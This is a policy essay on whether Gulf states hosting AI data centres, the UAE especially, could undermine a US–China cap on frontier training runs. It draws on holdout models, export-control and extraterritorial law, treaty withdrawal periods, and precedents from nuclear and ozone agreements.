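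Supply is the main obstacle to replacing American chips with Huawei's. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its leading chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about 80 per cent of the H100's rated speed, so the year's output would equal at most about 160,000 H100s. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone should hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei has since planned large increases, but Chinese companies want those chips as well.

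A host would also find it hard to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, so a large Huawei order might end deliveries from Nvidia. For now, threatening to buy Chinese chips is therefore more useful to a host than buying them. The Chinese option will become more credible as Chinese output grows.

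### How long a seized cluster would stay useful

The answer depends on what the host wants to do with the cluster and on what other countries are doing. If it wants to match the leading developers, it has to keep up with runs that grow every year. Suppose that the largest run in the world took 5×10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and that the figure grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the seized site would need

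days = (5×10²⁶ × gᵗ) ÷ (FLOP the site performs per day)

to complete a run of the same size. With Epoch's chip projections and 35 per cent of peak speed, the first phase performs 7.6×10²⁴ FLOP a day and the full gigawatt 6.1×10²⁵. Epoch has estimated that frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year in the past. The table uses a factor of 4, and a factor of 2.5 in case money and electricity slow the growth.

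| Site and date | Months to match the largest run, growth of 2.5 times a year | Months to match the largest run, growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW, December 2026 | 8 | 17 |
| Full gigawatt, January 2028 | 3 | 9 |
| Full gigawatt, January 2029 | 7 | 34 |
| Full gigawatt, January 2030 | 17 | 138 |

Developers rarely want a run to last much longer than six months, because better methods appear in the meantime. By that standard, the first phase is already too small when it opens. The full gigawatt would be large enough until about November 2028 with slower growth, but never with faster growth. These figures generously assume that the host's engineers use the chips as well as a leading American company does. In an open race, a seized cluster would be competitive for less than a year.

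Seizing the chips is unattractive in a race because the host would fall behind. An agreement that stopped the largest runs elsewhere would remove much of that penalty, since the host could keep using the seized chips to reach a fixed target. The first phase could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days, or in 17 days after losing a quarter of its chips. If methods kept improving, each run of that size would also produce a better model than the last.

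The chips would stay useful longest for inference. A gigawatt cluster rents for $13 billion a year and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity, so rents could fall by 95 per cent before it made sense to switch the machines off. If rents fell by 30 per cent a year, that would take more than eight years, and the machines would probably wear out first. The host would need models to run, but it could download free ones.

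### The March strikes and outside protection

In March 2026 Iranian strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE and damaged two of its data-centre zones there. A zone is a group of buildings with its own power supply, so customers who keep copies of their data in several zones can survive the loss of one. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers kept in only one of the UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM.

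Amazon could move its customers' work to other countries. A government that runs its own cluster has nowhere to move its work, Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM. It would also need new American hardware to replace whatever it lost. The strikes therefore strengthened the supplier's position, and would strengthen it even more against a host that had seized its cluster.

Gulf hosts also depend largely on the United States to protect their clusters. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, which is little for a project of this size, but they do not stop drones or missiles. Air defences can, and the Gulf states buy much of theirs from American companies. Since 2024 the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status it shares only with India. A government that relies on Washington for interceptors during a war is unlikely to expel American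 engineers from a data centre.

The supplier also depends somewhat on the host. In an analysis from before the strikes, CSIS expected AI infrastructure to tie the United States more closely to Gulf security than its official strategy implied. The US government would want to protect an important American-run site. But American companies could also respond to the security risk by building less in the Gulf, and most of the capacity planned there can still be cut.

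Undersea cables are another weak point. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Cable cuts would most hurt a host that sells inference to foreign customers. A training run at a single site could continue, since nearly all of its traffic stays on site.

### Does the balance shift as capacity grows?

Bargaining power shifts towards the host once a cluster is built, but only partly. Abu Dhabi has 200 of a planned 5,000 megawatts in place, and Washington can withhold nearly all the chips for the other 96 per cent. If the whole campus were running, the UAE would mainly need replacements. With chips that last five years, a fifth would need replacing each year, so the supplier's threat would be weaker but would remain. Newer chips would also do more work for the same electricity, so a host cut off from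 them would fall further behind every year.

Installed chips strengthen the host's hand sooner if it only wants to exceed a fixed cap. G42's 35,000 approved chips would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but the full gigawatt could do it in under two days. A host with that much hardware could finish a forbidden run before losing the next shipment had any effect, provided it had the engineers and was willing to accept the consequences later.

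Vernon's theory therefore becomes more accurate for this purpose as the clusters grow, even in countries where the host paid for the chips. Before the chips ship, Washington can most easily set conditions on how a host uses them. G42's exemption expires in April 2027, when the full gigawatt should still be months from completion, so American officials will have an early chance to ask for such conditions.

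## What could a holdout do to an agreement among the main powers?

A host that stayed outside an agreement between the United States and China could undo it if a single large training run anywhere could cause a catastrophe, but would do limited damage if AI risk grows with the total amount of frontier training in the world. Either way, the host would need a developer legally free to train there, and American law would bind most of the companies due to use the Gulf's chips. No country has yet held out against a limit on AI training, so this analysis rests on economic models, law and experience from other fields.

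### Barrett's model

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements no outside authority can enforce do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reduced the argument to simple algebra. In its simplest form, each country chooses whether to restrain itself. A country that does so loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. If k countries restrain themselves, each of them gets k·b − c, and every other country gets k·b. Because b is smaller than c, no country gains by restraining itself alone.

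Take ten countries, with c = 10 and b = 3.5.

| Countries that restrain themselves (k) | Result for each of them | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 25 | none left |

Two countries would lose by restraining themselves, so they don't. Three would gain 0.5 each, and their agreement holds because if one left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the one that left would get 0. A fourth country has no such reason to join, because it gets 10.5 outside the agreement and only 4 inside. The stable coalition is therefore the smallest number of countries k for which k·b is at least c. All ten countries together would gain 250. The three-member agreement produces 75, of which 73.5 goes to the seven countries outside it.

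Raising the cost of restraint to 30 enlarges the coalition to nine countries, the number now needed to cover the cost. But full cooperation among ten would then be worth only 50. Barrett finds that, in general, a voluntary agreement can hold nearly everyone only when there is little to gain from it.

Governments that deal with each other for decades can punish a country that drops out, but Barrett argues that the threat works only if the others would want to carry it out. Suppose four countries have an agreement and one cheats for a year. To make amends, it restrains itself the next year while the other three do not. Each of the three gets 3.5 from that year, but would get 4 by forgiving the cheat at once. They will therefore forgive, and a government that foresees this will cheat. With three members, forgiving yields only 0.5, so the threat is believable, and the limit is again three members.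 Barrett concludes that getting countries to join is the main constraint, since the worst a member can do by cheating is what it would do by leaving.

Later economists have found larger stable coalitions under other assumptions, for example when countries can commit for a fixed number of years or when a defection causes a long and costly delay before a new agreement, so the number three is not a forecast for AI.

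The assumption that all countries are alike fits AI worst. Suppose instead that the United States and China each lose 10 by restraining themselves, and that each one's restraint is worth 8 to both. If both do so, each gains 6 overall, so their agreement holds. Now add a host that would lose 1 by restraining itself, and whose restraint is worth 0.2 to each country, itself included. It would lose 0.8 overall by joining, while the two powers would gain only 0.4 between them, too little to compensate it, so they would do better to leave it out. Similarly, in climate policy, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, as noted in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*

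This changes if restricted activity leaks to the host, which the simple model leaves out. One way to add leakage is to assume a fixed share of what members give up reappears elsewhere. In the ten-country example, 30 per cent leakage would cut the benefit of each country's restraint from 3.5 to 2.45, and the agreement would need five members instead of three to cover their costs. With leakage above about 68 per cent, even nine members would lose. Whether the agreement survives could then depend on the tenth country, though its own restraint is worth no more than anyone else's.

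### When one run is enough

Some dangers give the last country that power from the start. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a common good do not always add up. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds the dike along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. If one dangerous training run could harm everyone, restraint on frontier training would work the same way.

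In a variant of the ten-country example, each country still gives up 10 by restraining itself, but restraint is worth 35 to each only if all ten take part. With everyone in, each gains 25. If one leaves, the other nine have given up 10 each for nothing and will stop. A country that shares these payoffs would not want to leave, because it would lose its gain of 25. That is why Hirshleifer found that people neglect goods that depend on everyone taking part less than goods to which everyone's efforts simply add up.

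Problems arise when one country cares less about the danger than the others. Suppose the tenth country is a host that values avoiding the danger at only 4, perhaps because it thinks the danger is remote. It would lose 6 by joining. The other nine would gain 225 between them if it joined, so they would be better off even if they paid it anything from 6 to almost 225. The model does not determine the price, but a patient host could get much of what the others gain.

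A host that feared the danger as much as everyone else could not credibly make this demand, since it would hurt itself by carrying out the threat. Hosts therefore have a motive to sound unworried. An Emirati official who says that nobody will slow down may well believe it, but the statement would also be useful in a negotiation.

Several indifferent hosts would be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than one. If five of them each asked for 60, the total of 300 would exceed what the other countries stood to gain, and there would be no deal, even though each demand looks affordable by itself.

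Disease eradication is the best-studied real case of the holdout problem. Eradication fails if the disease survives in even one country, and Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows that the last country with cases decides the outcome for the whole world but considers only its own benefit. Its own risk also falls as its neighbours eliminate the disease, so it has less reason to finish the job. Smallpox eradication returned about 90 times what it cost. Yet the World Health Organization approved the first budget by only two votes, and in the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. With AI, the last country could be more tempted to hold out, because once everyone else had stopped, a host that believed its own training run was safe could expect to own the best model in the world.

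The main powers could pay a holdout to join, but they could also refuse it chips or restrict its trade, and each threat lowers the payment it can demand. A host can block an agreement by holding out only if it can carry out a dangerous training run, which depends on its hardware and on who would train there.

### Which AI risks fit which model

Loss of control over a system much more capable than people comes closest to being a risk that one holdout could impose on everyone. It is the main concern of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction through AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.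 If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These are rough guesses, and the second depends heavily on whether third countries can still buy chips. If the second is right, a holdout would turn a permanent limit into a delay.

The number of possible holdouts depends on how much computing a dangerous training run needs, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a deliberately cautious threshold. At 35 per cent of peak speed, about 1,100 H100s could do that much computing in a month, and a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would need about 550,000. If runs become dangerous near 10²⁴ FLOP, a great many governments and private companies could carry one out, but if the danger begins near 5×10²⁶, hardly anyone outside the United States and China currently has the hardware.

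As algorithms improve, a country needs less computing to matter as a holdout. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that export controls on chips have only gained time, because more efficient algorithms lower the computing needed for dangerous capability. It calls purely physical containment completely ineffective in the long run. That is too strong for a cap that parties can lower each year, and a leading developer can use the same algorithms. Still, a country with too few chips to matter as a holdout now may matter later without adding any.

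A single developer could also expose every country to misuse. If it published a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, copies would spread within hours and no government could recall them. Publication matters more here than where the model was trained, so a limit on hosting would be an indirect remedy.

Job losses and the volume of AI-assisted fraud and hacking are closer to Barrett's additive case, because restraint by some countries reduces the harm even if others carry on. Outsiders therefore have an incentive to benefit from that restraint without limiting their own AI work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about AI restrictions in general and adds that countries may sign safety agreements while continuing the restricted work in secret through classified programmes or private companies. A host's signature would therefore be worth little without a way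 to check compliance.

Military advantage fits neither model well, because each government cares about its position relative to rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which states cut back on verifying their systems to keep up in capability. A holdout far behind the frontier hardly matters here, but one close to it could frighten the parties into leaving the agreement even before the holdout has trained anything dangerous, and that may be the most serious damage a middle-sized country could do.

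### Whose law follows the developer?

A state can regulate its own companies abroad. American anti-bribery law has applied to American companies' conduct overseas since 1977, and American sanctions bind them everywhere. If Congress banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP by American companies and the subsidiaries they control, OpenAI could not lawfully carry out such a run in Abu Dhabi, whether or not the UAE signed the agreement.

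The law would have to mention subsidiaries, because most American sanctions programmes, though not those on Iran and Cuba, exclude foreign companies that Americans own. American officials could not search a data hall in Abu Dhabi, but they could question the company's managers at home, read its accounts and prosecute its engineers when they returned. A frontier run involves hundreds of employees and costs so much that it would be hard to hide from the company's own auditors.

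The UAE could pass a law forbidding companies on its territory from obeying a foreign cap. The EU tried something similar when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, by updating a 1996 law that barred European companies from complying. Total and others left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. OpenAI would be even less likely to side with the UAE, because its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing are in the United States.

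Moving the company itself would be slow, because it would have to persuade its staff to emigrate. The US government can restrict individuals as well as companies. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and several firms withdrew American engineers from Chinese plants within days.

Suppose the United States and China have joined an agreement that forbids a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but the UAE has not. Suppose also that a cluster in Abu Dhabi large enough for that run is available.

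OpenAI could not train in a holdout country because American law would still apply to it there. In May 2025 an unnamed American official said the most powerful training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Hosting that facility would not by itself make the UAE decisive, as long as American companies ran it.

A Chinese company would be subject to Beijing's rules. If Beijing enforced them badly, the American rule of November 2026 would still make it hard for a data centre with Nvidia chips to rent that much capacity to a Chinese tenant. Washington has worried about this route since the first Gulf deals. *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (Axios, 2025) reported fears that China could get access to American chips through Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other third countries. An analyst told Axios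 that the Gulf states would always hedge between the two powers.

A European or Indian developer whose government had stayed out would face no such barrier. Neither its home state nor the host would forbid the run, and American chip rules do not currently limit its size. The UAE could stop the run by joining and refusing the tenant, but the developer's home state could also stop it by joining, so the UAE would share its bargaining power with Paris or New Delhi.

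If the developer were G42 or the Technology Innovation Institute, the UAE would be both the host and the developer's home state. Only the UAE could forbid the training run, and other countries would have to rely on outside pressure.

| Developer of the run | Law that forbids it if the UAE stays out | What the UAE's signature would add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or another American company | American law | Inspection of the site |
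| Chinese company | Chinese law; American chip rules as a second barrier | Inspection, and a check on Beijing's enforcement |
| European or Indian company, home state outside | None | A ban on hosting the run |
| G42 or another Emirati developer | None | The only legal ban |

The first row covers most of the planned chips, since only a fifth of those in the 2025 deal would go to G42, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also reports. G42 could still finish the run in about two months with a single year's share if its engineers used the chips as effectively as an American company would.

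A developer could also set up a new company in Abu Dhabi with Emirati money and foreign staff. On paper that company would belong in the last row of the table, and the parties would have to decide whether its home country depended on its owners, its engineers or its place of registration. Sanctions officials have long dealt with companies set up to hide their owners. An agreement that applied only to a registered developer would encourage developers to set up new companies in this way.

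If a training run were spread over several countries, no host would see all of it. The developer's home state is better placed than any host to notice a breach, although it relies on the developer's records.

If the United States alone limited frontier training, it could slow progress worldwide for perhaps half a year. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate. In *America First*, mtslive starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether Washington could pace progress by itself. On that view, host countries would matter only as places where American companies might go, and American law would deal with those companies. But a longer limit would require China's developers to stop too, and third countries would then begin to matter.

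### Finke's four months

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a workshop in Seoul, Finke (2026) worked out how such an agreement should let its members leave, as they might want to if a holdout caught up. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation, while some countries with much weaker AI industries have not. Under this assumption, Norway, Sweden and Finland are in the agreement, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India and Malaysia are not.

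In Finke's scenario, a non-party that was well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties want to stay ahead, and each may withdraw after "extraordinary events", but only after a notice period during which it remains bound. If that period is longer than the construction, the outsider can catch up while the parties are still bound. Finke sets the cap at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months to build, but the fastest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four, so he recommends four months' notice.

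That notice period for withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in one sample. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months under Article X, although Finke's appendix gives six.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out the time the parties need to notice the building work and decide what to do. A party that gives notice a month after construction starts can resume training after five months, when a four-month build has been finished for a month. To be free in time, a party needs

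notice period ≤ construction time − time to detect and decide

If a build takes four months, and detecting it and deciding take one month, the notice period should be at most three months. If a build takes 12 months, the notice period could be 11 months.

Counting from the start of construction also doesn't work for the host states, because they will already have clusters. A cluster's owner could switch it from inference to training in days if its network allowed it, and the first phase of Stargate UAE could then finish a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in about 65 days. No notice period would protect the parties against that, so they would have to know what the cluster was doing or agree in advance on how to respond. Finke recognises part of this problem when he warns that construction could become faster if the cap is low enough to catch smaller sites.

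Finke may also overstate the threat from an outsider, because he assumes that the parties cannot predict or prevent its build-up. He admits that this may be wrong if they monitor computing on a large scale. The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), describes the computing used for AI as detectable, because it needs large sites, and as excludable, because governments can withhold chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten ways to find illegal training or hidden data centres, some of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. If the United States is a party, it also decides whether the outsider gets Nvidia's chips, and an order for several hundred thousand would give the parties many months' warning. The four-month scenario then applies mainly to a host that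 has built up its stock before the agreement or has found a supplier outside it.

Inspectors would help less. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that staff posted in laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide, but they would work only in countries that had agreed to admit them. The UAE has offered American officials a live view of G42's chips without signing any limit, so a country outside the agreement could allow some inspection, but it could also end that access.

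A holdout could also set off a race between the United States and China by starting to build a cluster. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal because of a cluster in the Gulf, China would probably give notice too, and both would spend the four months buying chips and preparing data for the day the cap ended. Finke sees this danger in agreements with a fixed end date, and it also applies to notice periods. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable non-party existed, though for a different reason. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and to disputes over withdrawals from other treaties, such as North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

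Omitting a withdrawal clause may not keep the parties in an agreement if a holdout could overtake them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances in some cases, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties could qualify. A government that felt threatened would probably leave anyway and argue about the law afterwards. A less drastic response would be a clause that raised the cap for everyone by a fixed step if an outsider exceeded it, so the parties could keep up without ending their agreement. Finke also proposes gradual increases, but ties them to progress on safety. Tying them to an outsider's actions would keep the two powers in the agreement, but it would also let that outsider determine how fast their cap rose.

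### Hosts acting together

Governments that host clusters could agree among themselves on what they would allow, as port states have done for shipping. Shipowners can register their ships in countries with lax rules, so in 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, wherever they were registered. A single strict port would have lost traffic to its neighbours, but shipowners could not avoid every port on a coast.

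The equivalent for AI would be a promise to refuse any run above a limit unless the developer's home state had joined the agreement and approved the run. This would close the gap in the third row of the table, where the developer and its host are both outside the agreement. Few governments would need to take part at first, because few countries have clusters large enough for such runs. This helps because small groups are more likely than large ones to cooperate fully in Barrett's model, although for some problems even three countries are too many.

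Hosts would find it easiest to promise to refuse banned training runs before the United States and China agree on a cap. Almost every customer that wants to train at that scale in Malaysia or the Gulf today has a home government that could stop it, so hosts would lose almost no business by promising. Once a cap existed, companies shut out elsewhere might offer a high price for a place to train, and each host would be tempted to accept. Refusals by four hosts would achieve little if the fifth had room for the run. Hosts could make the promise conditional on an agreement between the two powers, which would answer the objection in Washington and Beijing that training would just move abroad. A host that later accepted a banned run would publicly break its promise, though a government offered several billion dollars might do so anyway.

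Without an agreement among the main powers, host countries that refused to allow frontier training would barely slow anyone, because American and Chinese companies would train at home, where most of the computing capacity is.

The same group could instead act as a cartel and demand payment for its restraint. The main powers might prefer that to separate negotiations, because a single bargainer has a reason to keep the total demand low enough for a deal, while hosts bargaining separately don't. In the earlier example, five hosts that each ask for 60 make a deal impossible, but a bloc that asks for 100 still leaves the other five countries 25 better off between them.

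The obstacles are mostly political. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh compete for the same chips and customers. India puts innovation ahead of restraint in its guidelines, and Malaysia would need new legislation to control what tenants do with their own machines. Norway could probably sign most easily, but its promise alone would change little. None of these governments has proposed such a pact.

G42 is the hardest case for a group of this kind. A promise to turn away tenants would still let the UAE train its own models at any size, and extending that promise to its own developers would amount to joining the cap. The other hosts would have no inspectors in Abu Dhabi and little to withhold from the UAE, but the United States could write the same condition into G42's export licences, whether or not the hosts had agreed on anything.

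## How did earlier agreements win over states that held out?

Earlier agreements won over most holdouts by paying them, restricting their trade, or making sure they would gain nothing from staying out. India and Saudi Arabia did better by waiting, because the United States came to want their partnership more than its original terms. None of these agreements dealt with AI, so their relevance to countries that host AI clusters depends on how similar the situations are.

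| State and issue | What others offered or threatened | When it moved | How the arrangement has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, nuclear fuel | Reactor technology, equal terms with its neighbours | 2009 | Kept so far |
| Saudi Arabia, nuclear fuel | The UAE's terms, then much looser ones | Signed in 2026, without the ban | Not yet in force |
| India, nuclear trade | A cut-off from suppliers, then a waiver | 2008, keeping its weapons | Still in place |
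| Kazakhstan, Soviet warheads | Aid, investment, security assurances | 1992 to 1995 | Kept |
| Ukraine, Soviet warheads | Reactor fuel, aid, security assurances | 1994 to 1996 | Ukraine kept its side; Russia invaded |
| China and India, ozone | A trade ban and a fund | 1991 and 1992 | Mostly kept |
| UAE, minimum tax | Other countries would collect the tax | 2025 | Kept, but weakened for American companies |

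Even the quickest of these moves, the UAE's nuclear promise, took 13 months from its first policy paper to a signed ban. If frontier training runs keep growing at their past rate, they could more than quadruple in size during a negotiation of that length.

### The UAE gives up enrichment

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, from less than 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 5 per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can produce material for either. Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, is another route to a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich and reprocess under inspection. A government that gives up both is promising more than the treaty requires.

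The UAE wanted foreign reactors, but other governments doubted its intentions. To reassure them, it published a policy paper in April 2008, and it signed a memorandum with the United States a day later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the paper, the UAE said it would buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making it. Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, signed a cooperation agreement on 15 January 2009. The two governments then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on making fuel in the UAE, according to her successor's memo to President Obama, printed in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). They signed the new version on 21 May, and it took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

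Article 7 of the US-UAE nuclear cooperation agreement bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. In return, the United States allowed exports of reactors and fuel for 30 years and promised to try to maintain the fuel supply. If the UAE materially breaks the ban, Washington can stop cooperating, demand its equipment back and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. It must pay the market value of anything it takes back. If the breach was not deliberate and the UAE can correct it, Washington must try to give it time to do so. The ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as equipment or material supplied under it remains in the country.

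The UAE also won a promise that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons would get better terms. If one does, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it cannot insist on an amendment.

So far the UAE has kept its promise. Days after the agreement took effect, it chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah, and the last of them started in 2024. Article 7 covers the whole of the UAE, so enriching uranium with French help would also have broken the promise, although critics pointed out at the time that the American restriction did not apply to other possible suppliers, such as France, according to Arms Control Today. The promise was also easy to keep, because the UAE had no enrichment plant to close and buying fuel for four reactors was cheaper than making it would have been.

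### Saudi Arabia's refusal

Saudi Arabia signed its own memorandum with Washington in 2008, but it wanted to make its own nuclear fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* quotes the Saudi energy minister as saying in 2019, "We want to go for the full cycle." For more than a decade, Riyadh refused both a ban on enrichment and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to a country's sites (Arms Control Association, 2026). Saudi officials have long said that they could turn to China or Russia instead, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*.

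Under President Biden, the United States offered Saudi Arabia a security guarantee and civil nuclear help if it recognised Israel. The war in Gaza ended that effort, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The Trump administration then dropped both old conditions, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

The new U.S.-Saudi agreement starts with a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in the kingdom makes commercial sense. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to as much as 20 per cent after a second study. At 20 per cent, most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done. Instead of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA would get extra access only to sites that work with the Americans. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation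 Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Riyadh could still pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the first study comes out against it. That term may be in one of two classified side letters.

The U.S.-Saudi civilian nuclear deal was not yet in force in early December 2026. It could take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted against it, and Trump could veto a resolution to block it (WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*). The two governments would still have to exchange letters. Trump has suggested that he may withhold his letter until Riyadh recognises Israel (Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026), although the agreement contains no such condition. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could make the deal difficult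 to carry out (AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

Saudi Arabia has therefore won most of what it wanted, on paper, by refusing for about 18 years. The UAE could now invoke its equal-terms clause, and a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry accused Washington of discriminating between countries (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*).

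### India's waiver

India never signed the NPT. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, so its power stations ran short of uranium. It still did not accept the inspections, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

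The suppliers moved first when President George W. Bush offered in 2005 to reopen nuclear trade with India. He wanted India as a partner, not least because of China. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the other eight outside inspection for military use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exception for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to resist. They gave way on 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure and a statement from India reaffirming its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

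Since its nuclear deal with the United States, India has kept its weapons and bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and others. The United States got less from it. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal, although the Bush administration had presented reactor sales as one of the benefits.

### How far nuclear fuel resembles chips

Washington got its strictest terms from the UAE in the nuclear agreement before it had supplied anything. It has yet to supply most of the UAE's chips, so it could likewise make supply conditional on the UAE giving up frontier training. But the nuclear agreement gives the UAE much more security than it has on chips. The agreement lasts 30 years and includes compensation, time to correct mistakes and a promise of equal treatment, whereas the UAE's access to chips depends on exemptions that Washington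 can withdraw without notice. The UAE would probably want a lasting promise on chips in return for a lasting promise on training.

A host that gave up frontier training could keep the useful part of the technology by running inference on models from abroad, just as a country without enrichment can run reactors on imported fuel. But several countries sell reactor fuel, while a few companies in the United States and China make the leading models. Al Bannai's complaint about being a hostage to whoever controls a model's weights would therefore be harder to answer than a similar complaint about fuel.

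Limits on training would also be harder to check than limits on enrichment. Enrichment needs its own plant, with machines that a power station does not use, whereas one cluster can do both inference and training. The enrichment limit can stay fixed, because a bomb needs as much uranium-235 now as it did in 2009. A compute cap would have to fall as methods improved, so a host that accepted today's cap would also be agreeing to later ones it does not yet know.

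Saudi Arabia's refusal would be harder to repeat with chips. Riyadh could wait 18 years because it had oil for energy and could turn to other reactor builders. A government that refused Nvidia's terms for even three years would miss much of the AI boom it wanted to join, and Huawei could not yet replace Nvidia. India's case is more worrying for anyone designing a limit, because India won its exception through its political value. If Washington valued its ties with Riyadh or New Delhi enough for other reasons, it might trade away a training limit as it traded away the enrichment ban.

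### Kazakhstan and Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,400 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Kazakhstan and about 1,900 were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so neither new government could fire the missiles as they stood, and neither had the plants to service the warheads. But both governments controlled the land around the weapons.

Kazakhstan hesitated for a few months before agreeing to give up its nuclear weapons. President Nursultan Nazarbayev wanted protection from his much larger neighbours, and in May 1992 he joined a collective security treaty led by Russia. Eight days later, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol, in which they promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan's parliament approved the NPT in December 1993, as the United States agreed to pay about $85 million towards dismantling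 the missiles. President Clinton then raised other American aid to more than $300 million a year. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995.

That arrangement has held. Kazakhstan has never tried to get nuclear weapons back, and since 2019 it has stored a reserve of low-enriched uranium for the IAEA. Countries can buy from the reserve if their supplier cuts them off for political reasons. The UAE contributed $10 million towards it. No such reserve exists for chips, and building one would be difficult because the chips would be out of date within a few years.

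Ukraine took longer. In 1993 many members of its parliament wanted to keep some of the missiles or get a much higher price for them, and parliament claimed ownership of the weapons. In November parliament ratified START, the Soviet-American arms treaty, on condition that it covered only 42 per cent of the warheads. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) explains that the ownership claim fitted poorly with the NPT, which has one category for countries that tested weapons before 1967 and another for all other countries, but none for a country that inherited them.

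Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and it could not pay Russia for energy. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on a staged exchange. Within ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would deliver 100 tonnes of fuel for Ukrainian power reactors. The United States promised at least $175 million for dismantling and advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries. Each side could see what the other had delivered before going much further. Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994, and the last warheads left the country in June 1996.

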